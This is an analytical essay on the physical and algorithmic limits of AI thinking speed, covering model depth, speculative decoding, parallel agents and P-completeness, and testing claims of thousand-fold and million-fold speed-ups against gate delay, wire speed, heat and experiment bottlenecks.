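### Fewer layers, or layers with fewer stages

Changing the model's structure shortens the pass itself. In the usual design, the feed-forward part of each layer runs after the attention part. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* says in a footnote that a model can instead run both on the same input and add the results, which roughly halves the number of sequential operations. For Llama 3.1 8B the saving would be smaller. Each layer has six matrix stages, four in attention and two in the feed-forward part, so running the two parts side by side leaves four. That reduces the total from 192 stages to 128 and makes the pass at most 1.5 times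 as fast. The model would have to be trained this way from the start, or at least retrained.

A designer could also use fewer, wider layers. Suppose a model has as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B but only 16 layers. With one patch of silicon per layer, the distance signals travel per token falls by about 30% and the gate delay roughly halves. If we ignore heat, the time per pass falls from 380 nanoseconds to about 225, a speed-up of 1.7 times. On a machine with many chips, the number of synchronisations would also halve.

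However, shallower models tend to be less capable. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which networks learned to control a simulated human body. A network with eight layers of width 256 did better than one with four layers of width 4,096. Language models may behave differently, but there are also theoretical reasons to expect depth to matter, since a shallow network must be exponentially wider to compute some functions that a deep network computes easily.

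### Extra tokens near the physical limits

On today's chips, checking a few more tokens takes little extra time because the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle. Close to the physical limits, the extra work matters more because it produces heat.

In the heat-limited layout of Llama 3.1 8B with a patch for each layer, a pass takes about 900 nanoseconds. Drafted tokens can follow one another through it, with the second entering layer 1 as the first moves on to layer 2. Checking five drafted tokens behind the last confirmed one then takes as long as 37 layers instead of 32, and a one-layer drafter adds the time of about 5 more. But six tokens also produce six times as much heat, so the machine has to be larger. By the earlier estimate for heat and distance, the time per pass roughly doubles, to 1.8 microseconds. At 3.69 tokens per pass, the speed-up still grows by a factor of 1.8, from 220,000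 to about 400,000.

Diffusion would do worse on such a machine. DiffusionGemma processes each block about 12 times, so it does about 12 times as much work per finished token, and nearly all the energy for that work becomes heat.

Gains also can't always be multiplied together. Speculative decoding and diffusion both raise the number of tokens per pass, so a system that uses one may have little left to gain from the other. A measured speed may also already include speculative decoding, as Cerebras's figure for Kimi K2.6 does, and multiplying it by the gain from speculative decoding would count that gain twice.

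### Parallel agents

Many copies of a model can work on a project at once, but how much time this saves depends on the project's critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Suppose a piece of software needs 2 hours of design, then 20 separate modules that take an hour each, then 3 hours of testing. One agent would take 25 hours. Twenty agents would take 6, and adding more wouldn't shorten that. Making each agent twice as fast would halve either time.

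Copies also help when success depends partly on luck and a correct answer is easy to recognise, as with a proof that a computer can check. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts run at the same time have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and they take no longer than a single attempt. In practice the chance is probably lower, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

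When there is no easy way to check answers, the copies can take a majority vote. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu et al.) reviews experiments that compared one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote among shorter ones. For the same total number of tokens, the long chain was more accurate on four sets of maths problems. On graduate-level science questions, adding more votes eventually stopped raising accuracy, while lengthening the chain kept raising it up to the model's context limit. Voting still finishes sooner because the short chains run at the same time, so it may suit someone who needs a quick answer more than the best one.

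### Problems with no known shortcut

Some computations that look sequential can be done in parallel. Adding a million numbers one by one takes almost a million steps, but a tree of adders needs only 20 levels. Computer scientists consider a problem efficiently parallelizable if the number of sequential steps grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input size, and the number of processors grows no faster than a polynomial in that size.

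For other problems, nobody has found such a method. One is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given circuit of logic gates from given inputs. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order, since each may need the results of earlier ones. In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that this problem is P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and a P-complete problem is one into which every other problem in P can be translated efficiently. An efficient parallel method for the circuit value problem would therefore work for every problem in P.

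Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but no one has proved it. Even if they are right, that rules out only very large reductions in the number of steps. A method that cut a million steps to a thousand could still exist. The conjecture also concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and the cases that come up in practice may be easier.

Rivest's time-lock puzzle relies on a separate conjecture, that repeated squarings must run in order. Nobody has proved this, or that repeated squaring is P-complete. The puzzle also fails if someone finds the prime factors of *n*, and many computers can share the work of factoring.

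Liu and colleagues argue that many tasks people want AI to do are sequential in this sense, including mathematical reasoning, planning and predicting physical systems. Their simplest example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so eight cases define the rule. All the cells can update at once, but predicting a cell's state many steps later is P-complete. Liu and colleagues argue that solving maths problems is similar, because each intermediate result feeds into later ones.

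Liu and colleagues cite earlier work proving that one pass through a transformer, the usual design for language models, can only solve problems that need a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and limited precision. Writing out reasoning gets around this limit because each token adds another pass. Liu and colleagues call such models "provably incapable" of solving sequential problems in a single pass, but this claim depends on the unproved conjecture that those problems have no efficient parallel solution.

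By their own theorem, a diffusion model that is built on such a network and produces an output of fixed size can solve only the problems that a fixed number of parallel steps could solve, even with unlimited refining passes. This might help explain why DiffusionGemma loses the most on AIME, where its score rises from 69 to 84 when it writes one token at a time. But the theorem assumes a particular kind of training and does not cover outputs that grow with the problem. DiffusionGemma writes long answers block by block, and each block depends on the ones before it, so it can still carry out a long chain of reasoning, though with fewer sequential steps per page of text.

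## Judging claims of ten-fold, thousand-fold and million-fold speed-ups

Estimates of how fast AI could think range from half human speed to more than a million times human speed. They differ so much partly because they describe different machines. Some are for human brains copied into a computer, some for language models of the next few years, and some for any machine that physics allows.

### What each claim is about

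Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes a well-known description of a very fast mind from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book Superintelligence. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces a brain in enough detail to think as it does. At 10,000 times human speed, he writes, an emulation could get through a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in half a day. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is about right, since a million eight-hour days come to 913 years of non-stop thought. (He is less careful with a dropped teacup, which he says a 10,000-fold mind could watch for several hours. A fall of one metre would seem to last about 75 minutes.)

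AISafety.info's introductory text *Will AI be able to think faster than humans?* treats the speed of brain emulations as a lower bound on how fast AI could think. It argues that if a copied brain could run that fast, other AI systems might think at millions of times human speed or more. It does not claim this for current systems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, asked readers of TIME in March 2023 to picture a hostile superhuman AI as an alien civilisation "thinking at millions of times human speeds". This is an image rather than an estimate for a particular machine, and his case doesn't rest mainly on speed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster ones, and wrote that sped-up humans "would not constitute superintelligences".

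Forecasts for language models are much lower. *What will GPT 2030 look like*, by Jacob Steinhardt, estimates five times human speed, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. It says a developer could reach 125 times by paying five times as much per operation. At that speed, 360,000 agents running on the developer's hardware could each do a year's work in three days. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes 300,000 copies of an AI researcher that think roughly 50 times as fast as people.

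Hardware has already reached these speeds. Steinhardt's baseline for human speed is 380 words per minute, or about 8.4 tokens per second. Ordinary services in 2026 run at 60 tokens per second, which is seven times that baseline and above his central forecast for 2030. Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras's wafers runs at about 117 times the same baseline. At the more usual baseline of five tokens per second, the 50-fold speed in AI 2027 would be 250 tokens per second, and GPT-5.6 Sol has run at up to 750. Whether a model can do a researcher's job and whether there are enough chips for 300,000 copies are separate questions.

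### From neurons to gigahertz

Most of the million-fold figures come from comparing neurons with transistors. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times per second.
2. A chip's clock ticks billions of times per second.
3. The work a neuron does for each spike takes a chip only a limited number of ticks in a row.
4. Enough circuits can do this work side by side, for all the neurons at once, without distance or heat slowing them down.
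5. Somebody knows what program to run.

The speed-up is then

speed-up = clock rate ÷ (firing rate × ticks per spike)

Dividing a 1 GHz clock rate by 1,000 spikes per second, with one tick per spike, gives a speed-up of a million. The most careful version of this calculation is in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It assumes 100 spikes per second and allows 1,000 transistor operations per spike, which gives a speed-up of 10,000. The page also says physics permits minds tens of thousands of times faster than people, "if not millions or billions".

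The first two premises are sound, apart from some disagreement about which firing rate to use. The fifth is an assumption about future science. So whether the argument holds depends mostly on the number of ticks and on distance and heat.

The thousand operations on the web page happen one after another, and each can use any number of transistors. The page's example is a spike whose strength changes at a thousand points along its path, with each change depending on the one before. The figure excludes deciding whether to fire, for which scientists have no agreed estimate, according to the page. It would be surprising if this decision took many more than a thousand steps. A typical neuron has around 1,000 inputs, and a tree of adders can sum them in ten levels, taking less than a nanosecond.

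AI chips offer a rough check on the allowance of 1,000 ticks for a round of neural firing. If Taalas's HC1 runs at 1 GHz, each matrix stage takes about 300 ticks, while even the smallest matrix multiplication on an A100 takes over 6,000. The allowance falls between these two figures, though a matrix stage isn't the same as a round of neural firing.

The calculation has no term for distance. AISafety.info does say that signals in a computer travel near the speed of light, millions of times faster than the 100 metres per second of the fastest nerve fibres. This is true of fibre and good cables, but signals in an on-chip wire with repeaters, at 150 picoseconds per millimetre, are only about 67,000 times as fast as in those nerve fibres. A machine as wide as a brain that relied on such wires could therefore send signals from end to end at most about 67,000 times as fast as a brain, and a larger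 machine would have less of an advantage.

### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil published *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* on 29 January 2024. He argued that a clock tick is not a unit of thought, because nothing useful finishes in one tick. He estimated the time per token from the length of the chain instead:

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

That gives 50 sequential tokens per second, about ten times human reading speed, though Erdil described the two as close.

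The 100 microseconds is the time an A100 needs for a multiplication large enough to make good use of its circuits. By Erdil's figures, the chip can finish a small multiplication in 4.5 microseconds. Two hundred small multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second if the operator was willing to leave most of the chip idle and could spread the model over enough chips. His estimate of 50 tokens per second therefore partly reflects cost.

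Since then, GPT-5.6 Sol has run 15 times as fast as Erdil's estimate, Kimi K2.6 about 20 times as fast and the HC1 340 times as fast. The HC1's model has only 32 layers, however, so Erdil's method would count 64 multiplications and predict 156 tokens per second. The HC1 is about 110 times as fast as that. Erdil's estimate is still close to the speed most customers get, since Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 write at around 60 tokens per second.

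Erdil made a second argument in the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, which is that speed means little without quality. If GPT-3.5 thinks faster than GPT-4 because its tokens arrive sooner, then a calculator thinks faster than both. He would rather compare total computing capacity. He also gave chess as a case where machines were good but slow. In 1997, chess programs on home computers could play at the level of the best humans only if they had far more time to think. (Another participant doubted that extra time would have been enough, since it helped human players more.)

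One participant replied that speeds should be compared only on tasks that both the machine and the person can do, preferably the harder ones. The participant estimated that the language models of the time worked at 10 to 100 times human speed by that measure. This seems better than comparing total capacity, which doesn't determine how long someone will wait for one answer.

### What dedicated hardware changes

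The best reply to Erdil's figure of 50 tokens per second is that it described the GPUs of the day. The engineer who proposed giving every weight its own circuit estimated a million-fold speed-up, which allowed too little time for signals to travel, but was right that the delays Erdil counted weren't fundamental. The HC1 later removed two of the largest delays, which came from fetching weights from memory and launching operations one by one.

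Another participant noted that multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices takes only about log *N* steps in a row, and concluded that a million-fold speed-up of human-level thought is probably feasible. The adder trees in a fast chip do work this way, but the delay also depends on the distance between steps, which grows with the square root of the number of weights.

A third reply was based on power density. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the silicon is a millimetre thick. The brain gives off about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. The participant took this 100,000-fold gap as a sign that silicon could run the brain's computations much faster. But silicon also uses more energy per operation. Erdil credits both the brain and an H100 with about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The H100's die occupies about 0.8 cubic centimetres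 and the brain about 1,000, so the chip does roughly 1,200 times as many operations per second in the same volume. This ratio still measures total work rather than the speed of one chain of computation, and it leaves out the volume of the cooling equipment.

According to a comment under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell, who has written about the brain's efficiency, concludes that a superintelligence on ordinary hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. He is comparing two machines, and he accepts that digital computers are about a million times faster than the biological brain. He argues that the brain's slowness is a good use of its small energy supply.

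### From ten times to a million

The table applies the time budget to five claims. "Small" means Llama 3.1 8B, "medium" means a model with about 30 to 120 billion weights, and "frontier" means a leading model such as GPT-5.6 Sol or one with a trillion weights such as Kimi K2.6.

| Speed-up | Tokens per second | Time per token | Main limit | Small | Medium | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
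| 10 | 50 | 20 milliseconds | Software and memory | Done | Done | Done |
| 100 | 500 | 2 milliseconds | Memory and links | Done | Done | Done |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 200 microseconds | Links between chips | Done | Almost (880) | No (200) |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 20 microseconds | Adders per chip; links for larger models | No (3,400) | No | No |
| 1,000,000 | 5 million | 200 nanoseconds | Gates, distance and heat | No | No | No |

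The ordinary services measured in 2026 ran at roughly 12 and 36 times reading speed, so a model can reach ten times reading speed without special hardware. A hundred times reading speed is well beyond those services, and a frontier model would probably need special hardware to reach it.

A medium-sized model is already close to a thousandfold speed-up. GPT-OSS 120B would have to run only 14% faster than the 4,400 tokens per second that Cerebras reports. Kimi K2.6 would have to run about five times as fast, and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly seven times. LIMINAL, the Nvidia study of future machines, puts the limit for large models at around 10,000 tokens per second without new algorithms, so a thousandfold speed-up for a frontier model looks achievable through better engineering.

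For Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 times reading speed means running three times as fast as the HC1. That chip is probably slow because it reuses its adders, and if so, three times as many adders would be enough. The chip would then give off about 590 watts, or 72 watts per square centimetre, which liquid cooling can handle. Reaching the same speed is harder for large models. In Llama 405B, each of the 378 synchronisations per token would have to take no more than 53 nanoseconds, about a quarter of what LIMINAL allows for a small group of chips. Light takes 10 nanoseconds to cross a two-metre rack through glass fibre, so the speed of light does not rule this out, but nobody has built such a system.

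### Llama 3.1 8B at a million times reading speed

The next table adds the physical delays one at a time, for comparison with the 200 nanoseconds per token that a million-fold speed-up allows. It assumes that the weights are built into the chip's circuits, so there is no memory to read, and that each layer has its own area of the chip.

| Delays included | Time per token | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
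| Gates only | 210 nanoseconds | 950,000 |
| Gates and travel, at the HC1's density | 380 nanoseconds | 530,000 |
| The same, spread out enough to shed 100 watts per square centimetre | 900 nanoseconds | 220,000 |

Gate delays alone take up all the time that a million-fold speed-up allows for each token. Signal travel and the limits set by heat raise the total to 4.5 times the allowed time. The cooled machine would cover 134 square centimetres, the area of 16 of the largest ordinary dies, so it would have to fit on one wafer or use very fast links. Picking the next token from 128,000 scores takes 17 more rounds of comparison, which add only about a nanosecond.

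Two uncertainties could change the result greatly. If the HC1's 200 watts serve 32 users at once, the energy per token is much lower, heat hardly matters and the speed-up is about 500,000. If a finished chip were slower than its gate count predicts by the same factor as Fieldhouse and Tang's digit-recognising circuit, the gates would take about 1.5 microseconds and the speed-up would be about 100,000. The claim fails in both cases, but by much less than the HC1's actual speed would suggest.

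### What would have to improve

In this model, cutting the energy per token tenfold has the same effect as improving the cooling tenfold, because either change lets the machine be smaller.

| Improvement | Time per token | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 nanoseconds | 220,000 |
| Half the gate delay | 820 nanoseconds | 240,000 |
| Ten times better cooling, or a tenth of the energy | 500 nanoseconds | 400,000 |
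| Wires at 14 picoseconds per millimetre instead of 150 | 320 nanoseconds | 630,000 |
| Faster wires and ten times better cooling | 250 nanoseconds | 810,000 |
| All three | 155 nanoseconds | 1.3 million |

No single improvement is enough. The energy saving looks the most achievable, since Davidson and colleagues cite a possible 200-fold gain with current technology. Cooling at 1,000 watts per square centimetre has worked only on small laboratory chips. Transistors are no longer getting much faster, so halving the gate delay would require shorter circuits, especially in the steps between matrix stages.

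The wires are the hardest part. Transmission lines already reach 14 picoseconds per millimetre, but they are wide. In the last row of the table, each layer's patch would be about 15 millimetres across and have room for fewer than 400 of the links that Jose and colleagues built. Those links would take about 5 nanoseconds to carry one list of 4,096 four-bit numbers, but the whole stage must finish in 1 nanosecond. Their capacity would have to rise more than tenfold without signals travelling any more slowly.

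Speculative decoding could instead raise the speed-up from 220,000 to about 400,000, by the earlier estimate, and it would combine with some of these improvements. It works less well on text that is hard to predict, which probably includes difficult reasoning.

### A model with two trillion weights

A million-fold claim about superhuman AI presumably concerns a model with more than 8 billion weights. Suppose the model has two trillion weights and 100 layers. At the HC1's density, it needs 2,000 square centimetres of silicon, a square 45 centimetres wide. If Taalas's next chips hold 20 billion weights each, as the company expects, the model would need 100 of them, one per layer.

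The gates in 100 layers take about 660 nanoseconds per token, which alone limits the speed-up to about 300,000 times reading speed. With one patch per layer, signals also travel 32 metres per token, which takes 4.7 microseconds in repeated wires. Each token then takes 5.4 microseconds in total, and the speed-up is 37,000. If the model uses all its weights for every token and as much energy per weight as the HC1, the hardware also has to be spread out to stay cool, and the speed-up falls to about 27,000. A mixture of experts that used a twentieth of its weights would avoid the extra heat, but its signals would still have to travel the 32 metres.

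These figures assume that passing a result to the next chip takes no longer than the signal's travel time. If each handover takes 200 nanoseconds, a hundred of them add 20 microseconds and the speed-up drops to about 8,000. With the 2-microsecond links of Cerebras's newest system, it would be just under 1,000. For a model of this size, whether a speed-up of several thousand times is realistic depends on how long the links between chips take. A million-fold speed-up is at least 27 times more than ordinary on-chip wires allow.

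### A brain emulation

A brain emulation has no tokens, so its time budget has to come from the brain's own delays. A participant in the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the brain 86 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 86 trillion connections. At the HC1's density, these would fill a square 2.9 metres wide, with an area of 8.6 square metres. Light in glass fibre takes 14 nanoseconds to cross it.

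A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. To run a million times as fast, the machine would have to send a signal across itself in 1.5 nanoseconds, but its optical fibre takes almost ten times as long. Most nerve fibres in the brain, however, are much slower than 100 metres per second. If the signals that matter travel at 10 metres per second, the machine has 15 nanoseconds, and the optical fibre is just fast enough.

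Heat depends on how much computing an emulation needs. Erdil puts this at 10¹⁵ operations per second. If every connection needs updating a thousand times per second, the total is 86 times higher. The table shows the highest speed-up at which signals can still cross the machine in time. It assumes Nvidia's best figure for Rubin, 2 × 10¹³ operations per joule, and cooling at 100 watts per square centimetre.

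| Operations per second at human speed | Nerve signals at 100 metres per second | Nerve signals at 10 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 100,000 | 570,000 |
| 8.6 × 10¹⁶ | 28,000 | 130,000 |

Bostrom's 10,000-fold emulation fits within these limits, but his million-fold one doesn't, at least on a flat machine with today's efficiency. Running a single mind would take from about 5 megawatts to 560, the output of a fair-sized power station. The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes fixed connections. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that a brain with hard-wired rules could not learn, and rewritable memory would take up at least twice the area. An emulation that had to model the chemistry inside each neuron could need far more computing than either row allows.

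### When experiments set the pace

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project that people would have spent thinking. If a research project is 80% thinking and 20% waiting for experiments, then by Amdahl's law, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 3.6 times as fast. Thinking a thousand times as fast makes it 4.98 times as fast, and no speed of thought can make it more than 5 times as fast. The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes this objection to forecasts of very rapid progress, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book.

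The engineer in the discussion under Erdil's post gave an example in which an AI designs a better engine in ten rounds. In each round, the AI does a decade of human design work in a day, factories make 1,000 candidate designs side by side in a month, and accelerated testing takes another month. The project takes about 20 months instead of 100 years, which is about 60 times as fast, even though the design work is more than 3,000 times as fast. Speeding up the design work a million-fold would shorten each round by only about a day.

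Another participant replied that a fast thinker could need far fewer rounds than humans do, by writing better simulations, choosing each experiment carefully and picking technologies that are quick to test, such as engineered cells. With three rounds instead of ten, the engine would take six months. The engineer answered that simulations also need real data, which takes time to collect, and that cells take hours to weeks to grow.

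Even taking in information from the outside world can be slow. Zheng and Meister describe a competitor who memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube in about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, taking in about 12 bits per second. A mind a million times as fast could memorise the cube in 5.5 microseconds, but a camera that takes 60 pictures per second needs 17 milliseconds to take one.

People who direct the work may also become the slowest step. Steinhardt guessed in 2023 that a model of 2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before it needed outside correction. If that means 24 hours of human work, a model running at five times human speed would need correction about every five hours, and one running at 125 times human speed would need it about every 12 minutes.

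The size of the effect varies by field. Mathematics needs no experiments, and a computer can check a proof, so a faster mathematician is limited mostly by the length of the argument. Speed also helps more than extra people do in mathematics. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide in the same series, gives the example of searching for a fact online. A person sped up ten-fold finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one.

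AI research lies in between. Making a new chip takes months of factory time, and training runs and other experiments take computing time that faster thought doesn't shorten directly. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so researchers who think faster might gradually speed up their experiments too.
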